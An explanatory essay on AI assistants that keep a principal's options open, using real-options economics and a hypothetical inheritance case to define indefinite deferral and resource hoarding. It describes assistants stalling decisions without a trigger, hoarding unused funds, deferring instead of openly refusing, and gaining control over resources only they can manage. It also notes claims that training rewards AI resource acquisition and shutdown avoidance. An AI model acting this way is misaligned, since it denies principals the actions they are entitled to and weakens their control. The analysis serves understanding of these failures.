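# Indefinite deferral and resource hoarding by assistants that keep options open

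## What it means for an assistant to keep someone's options open

An AI assistant that tries too hard to keep a person's choices open can fail that person through indefinite deferral or resource hoarding. In indefinite deferral, the assistant never decides that it is time to act. In hoarding, it accumulates money or other versatile resources that nobody ever uses. Both grow out of the sensible policy of keeping options open. For decades, economists have studied the same trade-off between acting now and keeping options open in firms that postpone investments and households that save.

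An assistant here is an AI system that not only answers questions but also acts on someone's behalf, such as by booking, paying, investing or applying for things. The person or group it acts for is the principal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes one vision of success in which the principal always gives coherent, continuous direction, and the assistant's task is to understand and follow it. Real principals rarely manage this. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI assistant to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and may end up with an extremely long layover. This happens because the traveller didn't say everything that mattered, not because the assistant's goals conflict with the traveller's.

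Watching what people do instead of listening to what they say helps only to a degree. Past behaviour is reliable evidence only about the kinds of choice a person has faced, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* points out, and someone who has never had $200,000 has never shown what she would do with it. Her wishes will also change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that priorities shift with age, with hunger and scarcity, and as a decision approaches. For example, people plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it is near. Choosing also changes preferences, since people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, mostly when they had no strong view to begin with. This is a problem for an assistant that waits for a person's wishes to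 settle, because a settled wish may form only after the choice.

An assistant that is unsure what its principal wants can protect the principal's choices instead of guessing them. Kanwal and Tran propose that the less confident a system is in its estimate of what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that preserve or expand that person's capacity to shape their own future. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly says that when a choice is hard, the assistant should help the person choose well and stay agnostic about which option is best. Heitzig and Potham go further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, on the ground that goals change and predictions of them stay uncertain. Instead, it tries to keep a wide range of possible goals within reach. How far such uncertainty justifies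 holding back is disputed.

### Options and their value

An option is a course of action the principal can still take, whether or not she ever does. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates this with two agents in separate locked rooms, only one of which has a key. The agent with the key has more power over what happens next, even if it stays in its room.

To exercise an option is to commit to it, which usually closes others. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990), a survey of how firms decide when to invest, says that a firm "kills" its option to invest when it makes an irreversible investment. An action is irreversible when the resources it commits, or the costs it causes, cannot be recovered afterwards. Irreversibility comes in degrees. A steel plant makes only steel, so when demand for steel falls, its owner will gain little by selling it to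 another steel company. An office computer can do many jobs for many buyers, but its resale value still drops well below the purchase price while it is new.

A general-purpose resource is one that serves many different ends. Money is the plainest example, and computing time and free afternoons in a calendar are others. By contrast, *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis and the environment, describes equipment as "dedicated" when it has one specific use and does not convert readily to another. Fishing boats are the usual example. An assistant that wants to keep choices open will lean towards resources like money, since they commit the principal to nothing.

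Discounting is the standard way to express the loss from delay. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a benefit once for each period of delay. With a yearly factor of 0.95, a $1,000 benefit counts as $950 today if it arrives next year and about $599 if it arrives in ten years. With a factor of 0.99, the ten-year figure is about $904. A decision-maker with a factor near 1 is very patient and loses little by waiting.

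Option value is the value of being able to decide later rather than now, when news may arrive that changes the choice. Pindyck illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 to build and will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected gain of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it gives up the first year's sale but avoids having spent $800 on a factory that is worth $550 if the price falls. The expected gain from waiting is $386 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $86.

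The same example shows when waiting is not worthwhile. If the factory costs less than $642, the sale lost by waiting outweighs the protection against a fall in price, and the firm should build at once. If the firm must build now or never, it should also build now, even at $800. Waiting would also gain the firm nothing if it learned nothing in the meantime. The OECD chapter likewise says that delay is pointless when further information cannot resolve the ignorance behind it.

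(The vocabulary is a mess outside this setting. Environmental economists often use "option value" for something else: the gap between what people would pay in advance for an uncertain benefit and the benefit's expected worth to them. They call the gain from learning before committing "quasi-option value". Writers on investment call a closely related quantity "real option value", and it is this family that matters for assistants.)

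### Mara's inheritance

In a hypothetical case, Mara, who is 34, has inherited $200,000 and told the assistant that manages her account to keep her options open. She can buy a share in a workshop for $50,000, which she could never get back. Owning the share would be worth $80,000 to her today, but that value fluctuates. She may also want a flat or a training course, but she hasn't decided about either.

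By simple accounting, Mara should buy the share because she would come out $30,000 ahead. The widget factory example shows why this may mislead her. The benefits might be worth only $40,000 next year, in which case she would be glad she had waited. But by waiting, she gives up whatever the share would have brought her in the meantime. She has to calculate how these compare, and the result could favor either buying now or waiting.

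Buying the share would leave her with $150,000, which may well cover the course and part of a flat, so the purchase rules out fewer options than "irreversible" suggests. Doing nothing can also rule out options, because someone else may buy the share or the course may stop taking students. An assistant that takes "keep my options open" to mean "do nothing" has therefore misread the instruction. Climate policy poses the same problem on a much larger scale, according to the OECD chapter, since money spent on controlling emissions may be impossible to recover, but delay may also change the climate irreversibly.

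### The two failures

Indefinite deferral is waiting under a policy that has no trigger, or one that will almost never be reached, although acting would serve the principal better. A trigger is the value or condition at which it becomes best to stop waiting and act. Suppose Mara's assistant reports every January that the workshop's value is still uncertain and recommends waiting another year. Each report is defensible on its own, but the policy behind them is at fault because no event that is at all likely would lead the assistant to recommend the purchase. The length of the wait doesn't make it a failure, since an assistant could wait five years for a price it had good reason to expect and still serve her well.

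Formal rules can have this defect built in. Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious criterion from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. Inaction always passes that test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the criterion would often recommend it in real situations.

A reserve consists of resources held against stated needs, up to the point where the expected benefit of holding one more unit is less than what is lost by holding it. A hoard is whatever the assistant holds beyond that point, with no use or release condition that justifies it. If Mara's assistant sets aside several months of living costs and the fee for the course, that money is a reserve. If it keeps the other $150,000 or so in the account because money is useful for nearly everything, and can name neither a purpose for it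 nor an event that would release it, that money is a hoard. Size alone doesn't determine whether something is a hoard. The whole $200,000 could be a reserve in the month before she buys a flat, and a small stock of travel vouchers could be a hoard if the assistant keeps renewing them for trips she has shown no sign of taking.

Deferral and hoarding reinforce each other. Mara's assistant keeps the money because she hasn't decided between the workshop, the flat and the course, and she might need funds for any of them. It postpones the decision because a larger balance would give her more choices. When the account reaches $220,000, she can consider a slightly bigger flat, which adds another option to compare and another reason to wait. Keeping that option open then requires more money. The assistant never commits to anything, and after ten years Mara is 44 and has a healthy balance but still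 no workshop.

### Behaviour that looks similar

An AI system that controls a growing pile of money raises an older worry, that such systems will gather resources for their own ends. Max Harms thinks that current training encourages this. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast episode on Harms's views, developers mean to instil human goals, but the training also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. An assistant that hoards is different because it holds the resources for its principal, who may want it to gather them. In *Corrigibility*, an essay on AI that stays open to human correction, Christiano (2017) wants an AI system to help him, among other things, "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them". What matters is whether the principal keeps that control. If Mara asks for her money and gets it, the assistant was at worst hoarding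 it for her, not taking it for its own ends.

Heitzig and Potham describe a case that falls in between, which they call inadvertent power seeking. A robot does research to empower a person and tells her all its findings, but only the robot can understand some of them, so its own power grows faster than hers. Mara's assistant might likewise spread her inheritance over forty accounts and contracts. All of them would be in her name, and in theory she could withdraw the money at any time, but only the assistant could manage them.

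An assistant can also seem to wait endlessly because it is incompetent. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks on a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. One version of the assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements, but sometimes it guessed wrong and put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the two stayed like that until the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. When there were blocks on all four sides of the person and the true goal was missing from the assistant's list of candidates, the person reached the goal in only 50 to 55 percent of trials. A second version ignored goals and tried to increase the number of positions the person could reach. It succeeded every time, though it took more steps on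 average than the first version did in its successful trials.

That stall came from a false belief and would have ended once the belief was corrected, but indefinite deferral can continue no matter how much correct information the assistant has. An assistant is harder to classify if it has a trigger for buying but badly overestimates how much the workshop's value fluctuates, and so resolves to buy only when the benefits reach $400,000. Its policy fits the definition of indefinite deferral, but the cause is an ordinary mistake. A useful test is whether the assistant lowers its trigger once someone corrects the estimate.

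Refusal is easier to recognise than deferral, because the assistant says no. Mara can argue with a no, overrule it or take her business elsewhere, but "not yet" gives her no decision to contest. The two are harder to tell apart when the assistant says no in order to protect her options. Heitzig and Potham expect, without a formal proof, that their robot would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believed that they most probably would not, since harm now means less power later. Suppose Mara wants to lend $150,000 to a friend with gambling debts, and the assistant holds the money back because a loss would rule out the flat. It has refused if it tells her so, but it has deferred if it suggests waiting until the friend's position is clearer and never says what would count as clearer.

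Prudent waiting is the behaviour most similar to indefinite deferral, since it comes from the same reasoning done well. The economist Claude Henry showed in 1974 that a rational agent who expects more information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this on people who made a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision, and report strong support for it. Such caution differs from deferral because it ends. Heitzig and Potham's robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it carries out an order, because the order may be a mistake and the act may be irreversible. But it eventually obeys, since otherwise the person could never achieve the goal behind the order. Their model also gives an optimal number of checks. If people give the wrong order 10 percent of the time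 and each step of delay reduces the benefit by 1 percent, the robot should ask once. By their formula, the discounted chance that the person gets what she wanted is about 0.89 with no check and 0.96 with one, and a second check lowers it slightly.

An assistant that waits until March for the workshop's audited accounts, and will buy if they are sound, is prudent in this way. But suppose it is waiting for a council ruling on whether the workshop may keep its premises. The ruling is due in spring, but the council postpones it to autumn, then to the following spring, then to autumn again. The assistant has a real trigger, since the ruling could change Mara's choice, yet by then she has gone eighteen months without the workshop. Whether one more wait is still prudent depends on how much difference the ruling could make and on what she would lose by waiting another six months.

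## When waiting is worth its price

Mara's assistant can use simple arithmetic to check whether the council's ruling is worth waiting for, if it considers only two dates, now and a year from now. The workshop share costs $50,000 on either date. The council will rule within the year, and the share will then be worth either $120,000 or $40,000, with equal probability. We can leave out interest for now.

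If Mara buys now, she will own a share worth $80,000 on average, a gain of $30,000. If she waits, she will buy only if the share turns out to be worth $120,000, so she gains $70,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $35,000. Waiting is therefore $5,000 better on average, so she should wait unless a year of owning the share would bring her more than $5,000 in income and enjoyment.

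Now suppose the ruling matters less, and the share will be worth $100,000 or $60,000. The average is still $80,000, so buying now still gains $30,000 on average. Waiting gains $50,000 or $10,000, which also averages $30,000. Mara would buy after either ruling, so hearing it first doesn't help her, even though it changes the share's value by $40,000. Any benefit she loses during the year, however small, is a reason to buy at once. An assistant that reports every January that the workshop's value is "still uncertain" may be right but have no reason to wait.

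The general condition is that news is worth waiting for only if it could change the choice. With V₁ for next year's value and I for the price, buying now earns V₁ − I whatever happens, while waiting earns V₁ − I or zero, whichever is larger. The two differ only when V₁ falls below I, and then by I − V₁. So, leaving aside the benefits lost during the year:

gain from waiting = probability that buying now proves a mistake × average size of the mistake

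In the example this is ½ × $10,000, or $5,000. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derives the same rule for any number of periods, which is to commit when delay costs more than this product. The size of the better outcome doesn't affect the comparison. If it were $200,000 instead of $120,000, buying now would gain $70,000 on average and waiting $75,000, so the difference would still be $5,000. If the worse outcome were $20,000 instead of $40,000, the difference would be $15,000. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, traces the name "bad news principle" to a later paper of Bernanke's.

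Bernanke adds that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if nothing is likely to reduce it soon. This applies to Mara's case because the council keeps postponing its ruling. If the ruling has only a one-in-five chance of arriving this year, and she would buy next year anyway if it didn't, a year's wait is worth $1,000, not $5,000. Her assistant should lower its estimate each time the council postpones the ruling, unless it has reason to trust the new date.

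### Option value is only one side of the comparison

Economists got this reasoning from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Arrow and Fisher considered a wilderness whose value is not yet known and which development would permanently destroy. A planner who expects to learn more about its value has a stronger case for postponing development than one who doesn't.

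In *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accuse the economist A. Myrick Freeman of confusing the option value of waiting with its net benefit. The option value is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. The net benefit is the option value minus whatever the person gives up by waiting, so it can easily be negative. In the first version of Mara's case, the option value is $5,000. If a year in the workshop is worth $8,000 to her, the net benefit of waiting is a loss of $3,000. In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher themselves say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which are "then balanced against costs in the usual way".

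The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices and choices of degree in which each further unit brings the same benefit. Economists dispute whether they extend further. If Mara could buy any fraction of the share, with diminishing returns, the prospect of news might not always lead her to buy less at first. Several economists found conditions under which it would, and some concluded that it often would not. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so caution may still be right when they are not met. They accept two exceptions, which they consider special and probably unimportant in practice. An assistant that can commit part of a sum should therefore generally expect a smaller first step to be better when news may come, but allow for exceptions.

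### A trigger for a value that keeps moving

The two-date example ends after one wait, but a real assistant faces the same choice again next year, with more news to come. It therefore gives up more by committing. Under Bernanke's rule, the size of a mistake includes what Mara would then pay to have her choice back, so buying can be a mistake even if the share is still worth more than it cost.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the case in which the value changes at every moment and the chance to invest never expires. Their opening example is a canal through the Everglades, but the model fits a workshop as well. It needs five quantities:

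- V is what owning the share would be worth today, $80,000 in Mara's case.
- I is the price, $50,000, which she can never get back.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility, roughly the size of a typical yearly change in V in percentage terms. Mara's is 20 percent.
- r is the yearly interest rate, 4 percent.
- δ (delta) is the cost of waiting, the benefits she loses by not owning the share, as a yearly share of V.

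V changes by random percentages, each independent of the last, a pattern known as geometric Brownian motion. If Mara is indifferent to risk, the share must return r a year in total, partly as benefits to its owner and partly as growth in V. The benefits account for δ, so V grows at r − δ on average. Someone who holds only the right to buy gets the growth but not the benefits, so δ measures the cost of waiting.

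Suppose the assistant picks a trigger, C, and buys when V first reaches it. Mara then gains C − I, but at some unknown later date or perhaps never. McDonald and Siegel show that, for this kind of random movement, the plan is worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^β

today. The factor (V/C)^β discounts the gain for both the delay and the chance that V never gets there. The exponent β (beta) determines how fast the plan loses value as the trigger moves further away.

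To find β, consider what Mara holds while she waits. The right to buy pays her nothing, so it is worth its price only if it grows by r a year on average. Its value is proportional to V^β, and the average yearly growth of V^β is (r − δ)β, from the growth of V, plus ½σ²β(β−1), from its fluctuations. (Fluctuations add to the average because V^β curves upward, so a rise adds more than an equal fall takes away.) Setting the total equal to r gives

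½σ²β(β−1) + (r−δ)β − r = 0

This quadratic has one negative and one positive solution. The negative one would make the right to buy more valuable as the share became worthless, so β must be the positive one:

β = ½ − (r−δ)/σ² + √[((r−δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

It remains to choose the best C. Raising the trigger by a dollar increases the gain by the proportion 1/(C − I) and shrinks the discount factor by the proportion β/C. The best trigger, V*, is where the two are equal:

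V* = I·β/(β−1)

Pindyck derives the same formula differently. He requires the right to buy to equal V − I in both value and slope at the trigger. If the slopes differed, the firm could do better by investing at a different V.

### Mara's trigger

At a waiting cost of 4 percent, r − δ is zero and the quadratic reduces to β(β−1) = 2, so β is 2 and the trigger is twice the price, $100,000. The share is worth only $80,000, so Mara should wait. By the formula for the plan's value, waiting is worth ($100,000 − $50,000) × 0.8², or $32,000, against $30,000 for buying now. At other waiting costs the answer can be very different:

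| Cost of waiting (δ) | Benefits lost per year at $80,000 | β | Trigger | Value of the best plan | What Mara should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $800 | 1.19 | about $319,000 | about $52,000 | wait |
| 4% | $3,200 | 2.00 | $100,000 | $32,000 | wait |
| 8% | $6,400 | 3.56 | about $69,500 | $30,000 | buy now |

McDonald and Siegel give a trigger of double the price as a rule of thumb for any project that has no expected growth and whose variance, σ², equals the interest rate. Mara's case meets both conditions, and a volatility of 20 percent is not unusual. It is about that of the stock market, and Pindyck calls it conservative for many projects.

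I think it is more useful for an assistant to know how little Mara gains by waiting at 4 percent. Buying today instead of following the best possible policy costs her $2,000. Waiting for too high a trigger can cost far more. Any trigger above about $133,000 is worse than buying today. Overestimating volatility could produce a trigger of $400,000, which is worth only $14,000, and a policy with no trigger is worth nothing.

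Some algebra turns the formula into a comparison that is easier to check. At the trigger,

δV* = rI + ½σ²βI

The left side is the benefits Mara loses in a year by not owning the share. The first term on the right is the interest she earns that year by keeping her $50,000, and the second is the value to her of avoiding a bad purchase she can't undo. At δ = 4 percent, the left side is $4,000 and the right side is $2,000 + $2,000. If she could get her money back at any time, the second term would disappear. According to *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, an investor in that position should just compare current net income with the current cost of the capital. Mara would then compare $3,200 with $2,000 and buy today.

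By the same comparison, Mara should stop waiting at the present value of $80,000 if waiting costs at least about 5.8 percent, or $4,700, a year. So the assistant can do without an exact figure for δ and only needs to find out whether a year without the workshop costs her clearly more or clearly less than $4,700.

### What moves the trigger

A higher cost of waiting lowers the trigger, as the table shows. At a very high cost, the trigger falls to the price itself, so the best policy is to buy as soon as the share is worth more than its price. But McDonald and Siegel report that even when a project's value is likely to fall by 25 percent in the next year, it can be worth waiting until that value is as much as 20 percent above the price.

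At the other end, when waiting costs almost nothing, the trigger can be so high that a person may never live to see it reached. At exactly zero, Mara should never buy. With δ at 1 percent, the share grows by 3 percent a year on average, and it would take about 138 years on average to climb from $80,000 to $319,000. Mara, at 34, has about a 29 percent chance of owning it by 64. Most of this wait has nothing to do with news, so an assistant that justifies it by pointing to uncertainty has misunderstood its own arithmetic. Even if the share grew steadily by 3 percent every year, she should still wait until it was worth $200,000, in about thirty years, because until then the interest on her $50,000 exceeds the benefits she is missing.

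More volatility raises the trigger. With r and δ both at 4 percent, the trigger is about $71,000 at a volatility of 10 percent and about $138,000 at 30 percent, so Mara should buy now in the first case. McDonald and Siegel explain that a large fall hurts someone still waiting no more than a small one, because she won't buy after either, whereas a large rise helps her more than a small one. This is consistent with the bad news principle, because good news raises the value of owning the share just as much as it raises the value of the right to buy it, so it can't be a reason to hold one rather than the other.

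Volatility makes options more valuable and makes people use them less. Pindyck thinks this explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them. Oil prices had fallen but had become harder to predict.

The effect of interest rates depends on what else changes with them. Suppose r doubles to 8 percent. If δ stays at 4 percent, as Pindyck assumes, the trigger rises from $100,000 to about $139,000, because Mara's unspent money earns more while she waits and the share grows faster too. If the share's expected growth stays at zero, as McDonald and Siegel assume, δ must also rise to 8 percent, and the trigger falls to about $82,000. Neither assumption is wrong, but an assistant that changes only the interest rate has picked one of them without noticing, and the choice moves the trigger by $57,000.

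The discount rate for Mara's decision is partly a matter of judgement. If a traded asset rises and falls with a project's value, the right rate can be worked out from market prices. Otherwise, Pindyck notes, no theory determines the correct rate without strong assumptions about the decision-maker's attitude to risk. No traded asset moves with the pleasure Mara would take in a workshop, so her assistant has to judge how patient she is. With expected growth at zero, her trigger is about $131,000 at a discount rate of 2 percent and about $82,000 at 8 percent. An assistant that uses a very low rate may therefore wait much longer than Mara would want.

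### When the model does not fit

The trigger depends heavily on the purchase being irreversible. Suppose that in the two-date example the other owners promised to buy the share back for $47,000. Mara's worst mistake would then cost her $3,000 instead of $10,000, and the news would be worth waiting for only if she lost less than $1,500 during the year. An assistant can sometimes help its principal more by negotiating such a promise than by waiting.

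Deadlines lower the trigger too. McDonald and Siegel leave out projects with a known last date, for which no simple formula exists, but they do say that on that date the investor should buy if the value is above the price at all, because there is nothing left to wait for. Mara's trigger would start below $100,000 and fall to $50,000 on the last day. If the share were worth $80,000 that day and her assistant were still holding out for $100,000, she would miss a $30,000 gain. Rivals have a similar effect, because waiting risks losing the share to another buyer. Pindyck gives the example of a market only large enough for one firm, where a company that expects a competitor may be unable to wait at all.

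The formula also assumes that σ and δ never change, which Pindyck describes as an abstraction from most real projects. If a workshop can close for the winter when business is poor, its value does not follow the model's simple random pattern. Mara's benefits may also depend on her age or on how busy she is. I would treat the $100,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate at most, and an assistant should probably recalculate it when her circumstances change.

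### When only acting brings the news

So far Mara gets the news whether or not she acts, since the council will rule on the premises no matter who owns the share. But she may have to work there to learn whether she likes the work or can find customers. Fisher and Hanemann call the first situation independent learning and the second dependent learning. If the news in the two-date example is of the second kind, Mara gains nothing by waiting a year. She will face the same price and the same average value, and she will have lost a year's benefits.

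In that situation the assistant should look for a cheap way to learn. Suppose Mara can rent a bench in the workshop for a few months to find out whether the share would be worth $120,000 or $40,000 to her. If the trial costs $2,000, it gains her $33,000 on average, compared with $30,000 for buying at once. She should pay up to $5,000 for it, the same amount she would have been willing to lose by waiting for the council. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) relates the two figures by showing that, for all-or-nothing choices, the option value of waiting can never exceed the value of the information.

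Acting can make sense even when the project looks like a loss. Suppose the share is equally likely to be worth $70,000 or $10,000, so buying it for $50,000 would lose Mara $10,000 on average. The owners let her pay $10,000 now and decide in a year whether to pay the other $40,000. She can learn the share's value only by working there. If it is worth $70,000, she pays the rest and receives a share worth $30,000 more than that second payment. If it is worth $10,000, she leaves. After subtracting the deposit, she comes out $5,000 ahead on average, while waiting gains her nothing. If the possible values were $80,000 and zero, she would come out $10,000 ahead on average, so greater uncertainty strengthens the case for starting.

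Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, draws this distinction for projects that take time to complete. Nobody knows how much effort such a project will need until the work is under way, but the prices of labour and materials change whether or not anyone is working. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, build on his analysis. A drug company learns whether a drug works by running trials, not by waiting. In the simplest version of their model, with no discounting and no outside news, the firm should begin whenever the expected remaining cost is below (1 + ½σ²) times the payoff, where σ measures cost uncertainty. At a σ of 40 percent, it should accept an expected cost 8 percent above the payoff, because it can stop if the work goes badly.

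Crouzet and Eberly suggest this explains why American spending on research falls much less in recessions than spending on buildings and equipment. Recessions bring uncertainty, which delays building a factory but can speed up research. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as the cost of stopping and restarting a research programme.

How much a person must commit in order to learn is a separate question. In Freeman's model, any development at all reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann object that this depends on the case, and that people can often get the information without any development. Finding out whether there is oil off the coast of California probably requires drilling, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without felling the forest. Similarly, Mara doesn't have to own part of a workshop to find out whether she likes working in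 one. If she can rent a bench, buying the share just to find out would be as poor a choice as waiting another year.

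## Waiting that never ends

If Mara loses nothing by waiting, the trigger formula implies that she should never buy the workshop share, however valuable it becomes. An assistant can therefore calculate correctly and still put a decision off forever. Having nothing to lose by waiting is one of four causes of endless deferral. An assistant may also face a choice in which no moment is best, leave the task to its later self, or judge a delay differently each time the moment to act arrives. In all four cases, an observer sees only that the assistant keeps putting off the decision, but a change that fixes one cause may not fix another.

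### Free waiting

Setting the cost of waiting, δ, to zero turns the quadratic for β into

(β − 1)(½σ²β + r) = 0

The positive solution is β = 1 for any volatility and interest rate. The trigger, I·β/(β−1), then requires dividing by zero, so no finite trigger exists.

The value of a plan makes the reason easier to see. A plan to buy when the share first reaches C is worth (C − I) × V/C today, which keeps rising towards V as C rises. With Mara's other figures unchanged (a share worth $80,000, a price of $50,000, volatility of 20 percent and interest of 4 percent), the plans compare as follows:

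| Trigger | Value of the plan today | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $40,000 | 11 years |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | 46 years |
| $1 million | $76,000 | 126 years |
| $5 million | $79,200 | 207 years |
| none | $0 | forever |

A higher trigger is always better than a lower one, but having no trigger is worst. By this standard, the $1 million trigger is better than the $200,000 one, even though Mara would be on average 160 years old when her assistant bought the share.

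Growth alone justifies waiting, as it did for most of the wait when the waiting cost was 1 percent. If the share grew by a steady 4 percent a year, Mara would gain $30,000 by buying today, about $46,000 by buying in ten years, and about $73,000 by buying in fifty years, all in today's money.

Waiting also looks free if the assistant doesn't discount and expects the share not to grow, because δ, the discount rate minus the expected growth, is again zero. The plans are worth the same as before, but the share may never reach the trigger. It has an 8 percent chance of ever reaching the $1 million trigger.

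Economists first found this result in the theory of stock options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share of stock at a fixed price. Robert Merton showed in 1973 that if the stock pays no dividends, the holder should never exercise the call before it expires. McDonald and Siegel point out that their investor is in the same position when δ is zero. A holder who waits earns interest on the purchase money and misses no dividends. If the call has no expiry date, the holder should therefore never exercise it.

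Waiting doesn't hurt the holder of a call option, because she can sell the option for more than she would gain by exercising it. But Mara probably can't sell her opening to buy into a particular workshop, so if she never uses it, she gets nothing.

In 1979, Octavio Tourinho met the same difficulty in one of the earliest models to treat a natural resource as an option. The owner of a reserve, such as a deposit of oil shale, may pay to extract the oil at any time and sell it at a price that fluctuates. In the model, unextracted oil gains value with every rise in the price, and extracting it brings no benefit beyond that price. The reserve is therefore like a call option on an asset that pays no dividends, and its owner should leave it in the ground forever. In reality, people do extract oil. The advice also conflicts with the model's assumptions, because if every owner followed it, no oil would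 reach the market and the price could hardly behave as the model assumes.

Tourinho escaped the paradox by charging the owner for holding the option. Adkins and Paxson (2013) think the model also needs a convenience yield, the benefit of having the physical commodity to hand. A refinery with oil in its tanks can keep running through a shortage, while one that owns only a deposit can't. Tourinho's owner never extracted because the model left out the usefulness of extracted oil. Similarly, an assistant that values Mara's share only at its market price leaves out the years she could spend working there.

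### A chance that may disappear

So far, we have assumed that Mara's opening lasts forever. McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that can disappear without warning, as when an inventor holds back a product and a rival launches a better one. For someone who is indifferent to risk, a yearly chance λ (lambda) of losing the opportunity has the same effect on the plan as adding λ to the discount rate and keeping expected growth unchanged.

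Suppose waiting is otherwise free, but there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone else buys the share. The assistant now discounts at 9 percent, while the share still grows at 4 percent. β rises from 1 to about 1.68, and the trigger becomes finite again, at about $124,000. Waiting for the trigger is worth about $35,500, compared with $30,000 for buying at once. Mara has about a 60 percent chance of getting the share before someone else does.

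With a smaller risk of losing the share, Mara's trigger is finite but remote. At a risk of 1 percent a year, it is about $366,000. She should buy today once the yearly risk reaches about 16 percent, and at 20 percent the trigger is $75,000. An assistant that correctly allows for a small risk may therefore still wait longer than Mara has to live.

The effect of a danger also depends on whether buying the share would protect Mara from it. A rival buyer gives her a reason to hurry, since he couldn't take a share she already owned, but a flood would destroy the workshop whoever owned it. McDonald and Siegel contrast their result with another of Merton's, for a stock that may suddenly become worthless, where the danger makes a call more valuable. Investors will hold such a stock only if it grows faster while it survives. The owner of the call benefits from that faster growth too, and loses less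 than a stockholder if the stock collapses. Mara would be in the same position with the flood. If the $80,000 valuation already allows for a 5 percent yearly risk of flooding, the share must grow at 9 percent for as long as the workshop stands. β then returns to 1 and the finite trigger disappears.

### No best moment

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock devised in 1983 about a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. The puzzle is when its owner should drink it. On any evening, she would do better to wait one more, but if she always waits, she never tastes it.

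An assistant could meet the same problem while looking for a flat for Mara. Suppose that after n weeks of searching, the best flat on its list meets a proportion n/(n+1) of her wishes, and that no flat ever leaves the list. The best flat meets half of her wishes after one week, 90 percent after nine weeks and 99 percent after ninety-nine. It improves every week but never meets all of them. An assistant that stops only when another week would bring no improvement will therefore never stop. The problem doesn't depend on uncertainty, because even an assistant that knew the whole schedule of improvements on the first day would have no best week to choose.

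A small cost of time changes this. With a discount factor of 0.99 a week, stopping in week n is worth

0.99ⁿ × n/(n+1)

Suppose that stopping a search at week n is worth 0.99ⁿ × n/(n+1), where the factor of 0.99 is a 1% loss for each week of waiting. Waiting one more week multiplies this value by 0.99 × (n+1)²/(n(n+2)), which is above 1 up to week 8, exactly 1 at week 9 and below 1 afterwards. The assistant therefore does best by stopping at week 9 or 10, for a value of about 0.82. With a weekly factor of 0.9999, the best weeks are 99 and 100, so a weekly loss a hundred times smaller makes the search only about ten times longer. With no weekly loss, waiting another week always increases the value, so the assistant never stops.

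Discounting doesn't always end the waiting. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that can take one unit of value now or postpone, then two units or postpone, then three, and so on, with any discounting already included in the numbers. An agent that tries to get the most value postpones every time and produces none. According to the encyclopedia, the same happens to an agent content with almost the most. In the flat search, an assistant willing to settle for 1 percent less than perfection would stop in week 99, but when the units grow without limit, no number of them is close to the best. An agent that satisfices by a fixed standard accepts the first outcome that is good enough, so it would stop in either case. If 90 percent of Mara's wishes is good enough, it stops the flat search in week 9.

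Mathematicians treat such cases as stopping problems. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines these as problems of choosing when to take a given action, on the basis of observations that arrive one after another, so as to maximise an expected payoff or minimise an expected cost. A standard theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee a best stopping rule:

- If the agent could look back over the whole future and pick the best moment with hindsight, its average payoff would be finite.
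- Never stopping is at least as good as the payoff that stopping later and later tends towards.

The flat search without discounting meets the first condition but not the second, because stopping very late brings a payoff close to 1 and never stopping brings zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 it meets both, because the payoffs from stopping very late also approach zero. The choice between n units and postponing fails the first condition because the best payoff in hindsight has no upper limit. Mara's purchase also fails it when waiting is free and the share's value fluctuates. The chance that the share's discounted value ever reaches k times today's level is 1/k, and this chance falls so slowly as k grows that the average of the highest value is infinite.

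A known last date also guarantees that a best rule exists, provided the number of dates is limited and the expected payoffs are finite. The agent can find this rule by working backwards from the last date, when it must take what it has or get nothing. The chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that this kind of solution extends to problems without a last date only under extra conditions, which ensure that problems cut off at later and later dates approximate the endless one.

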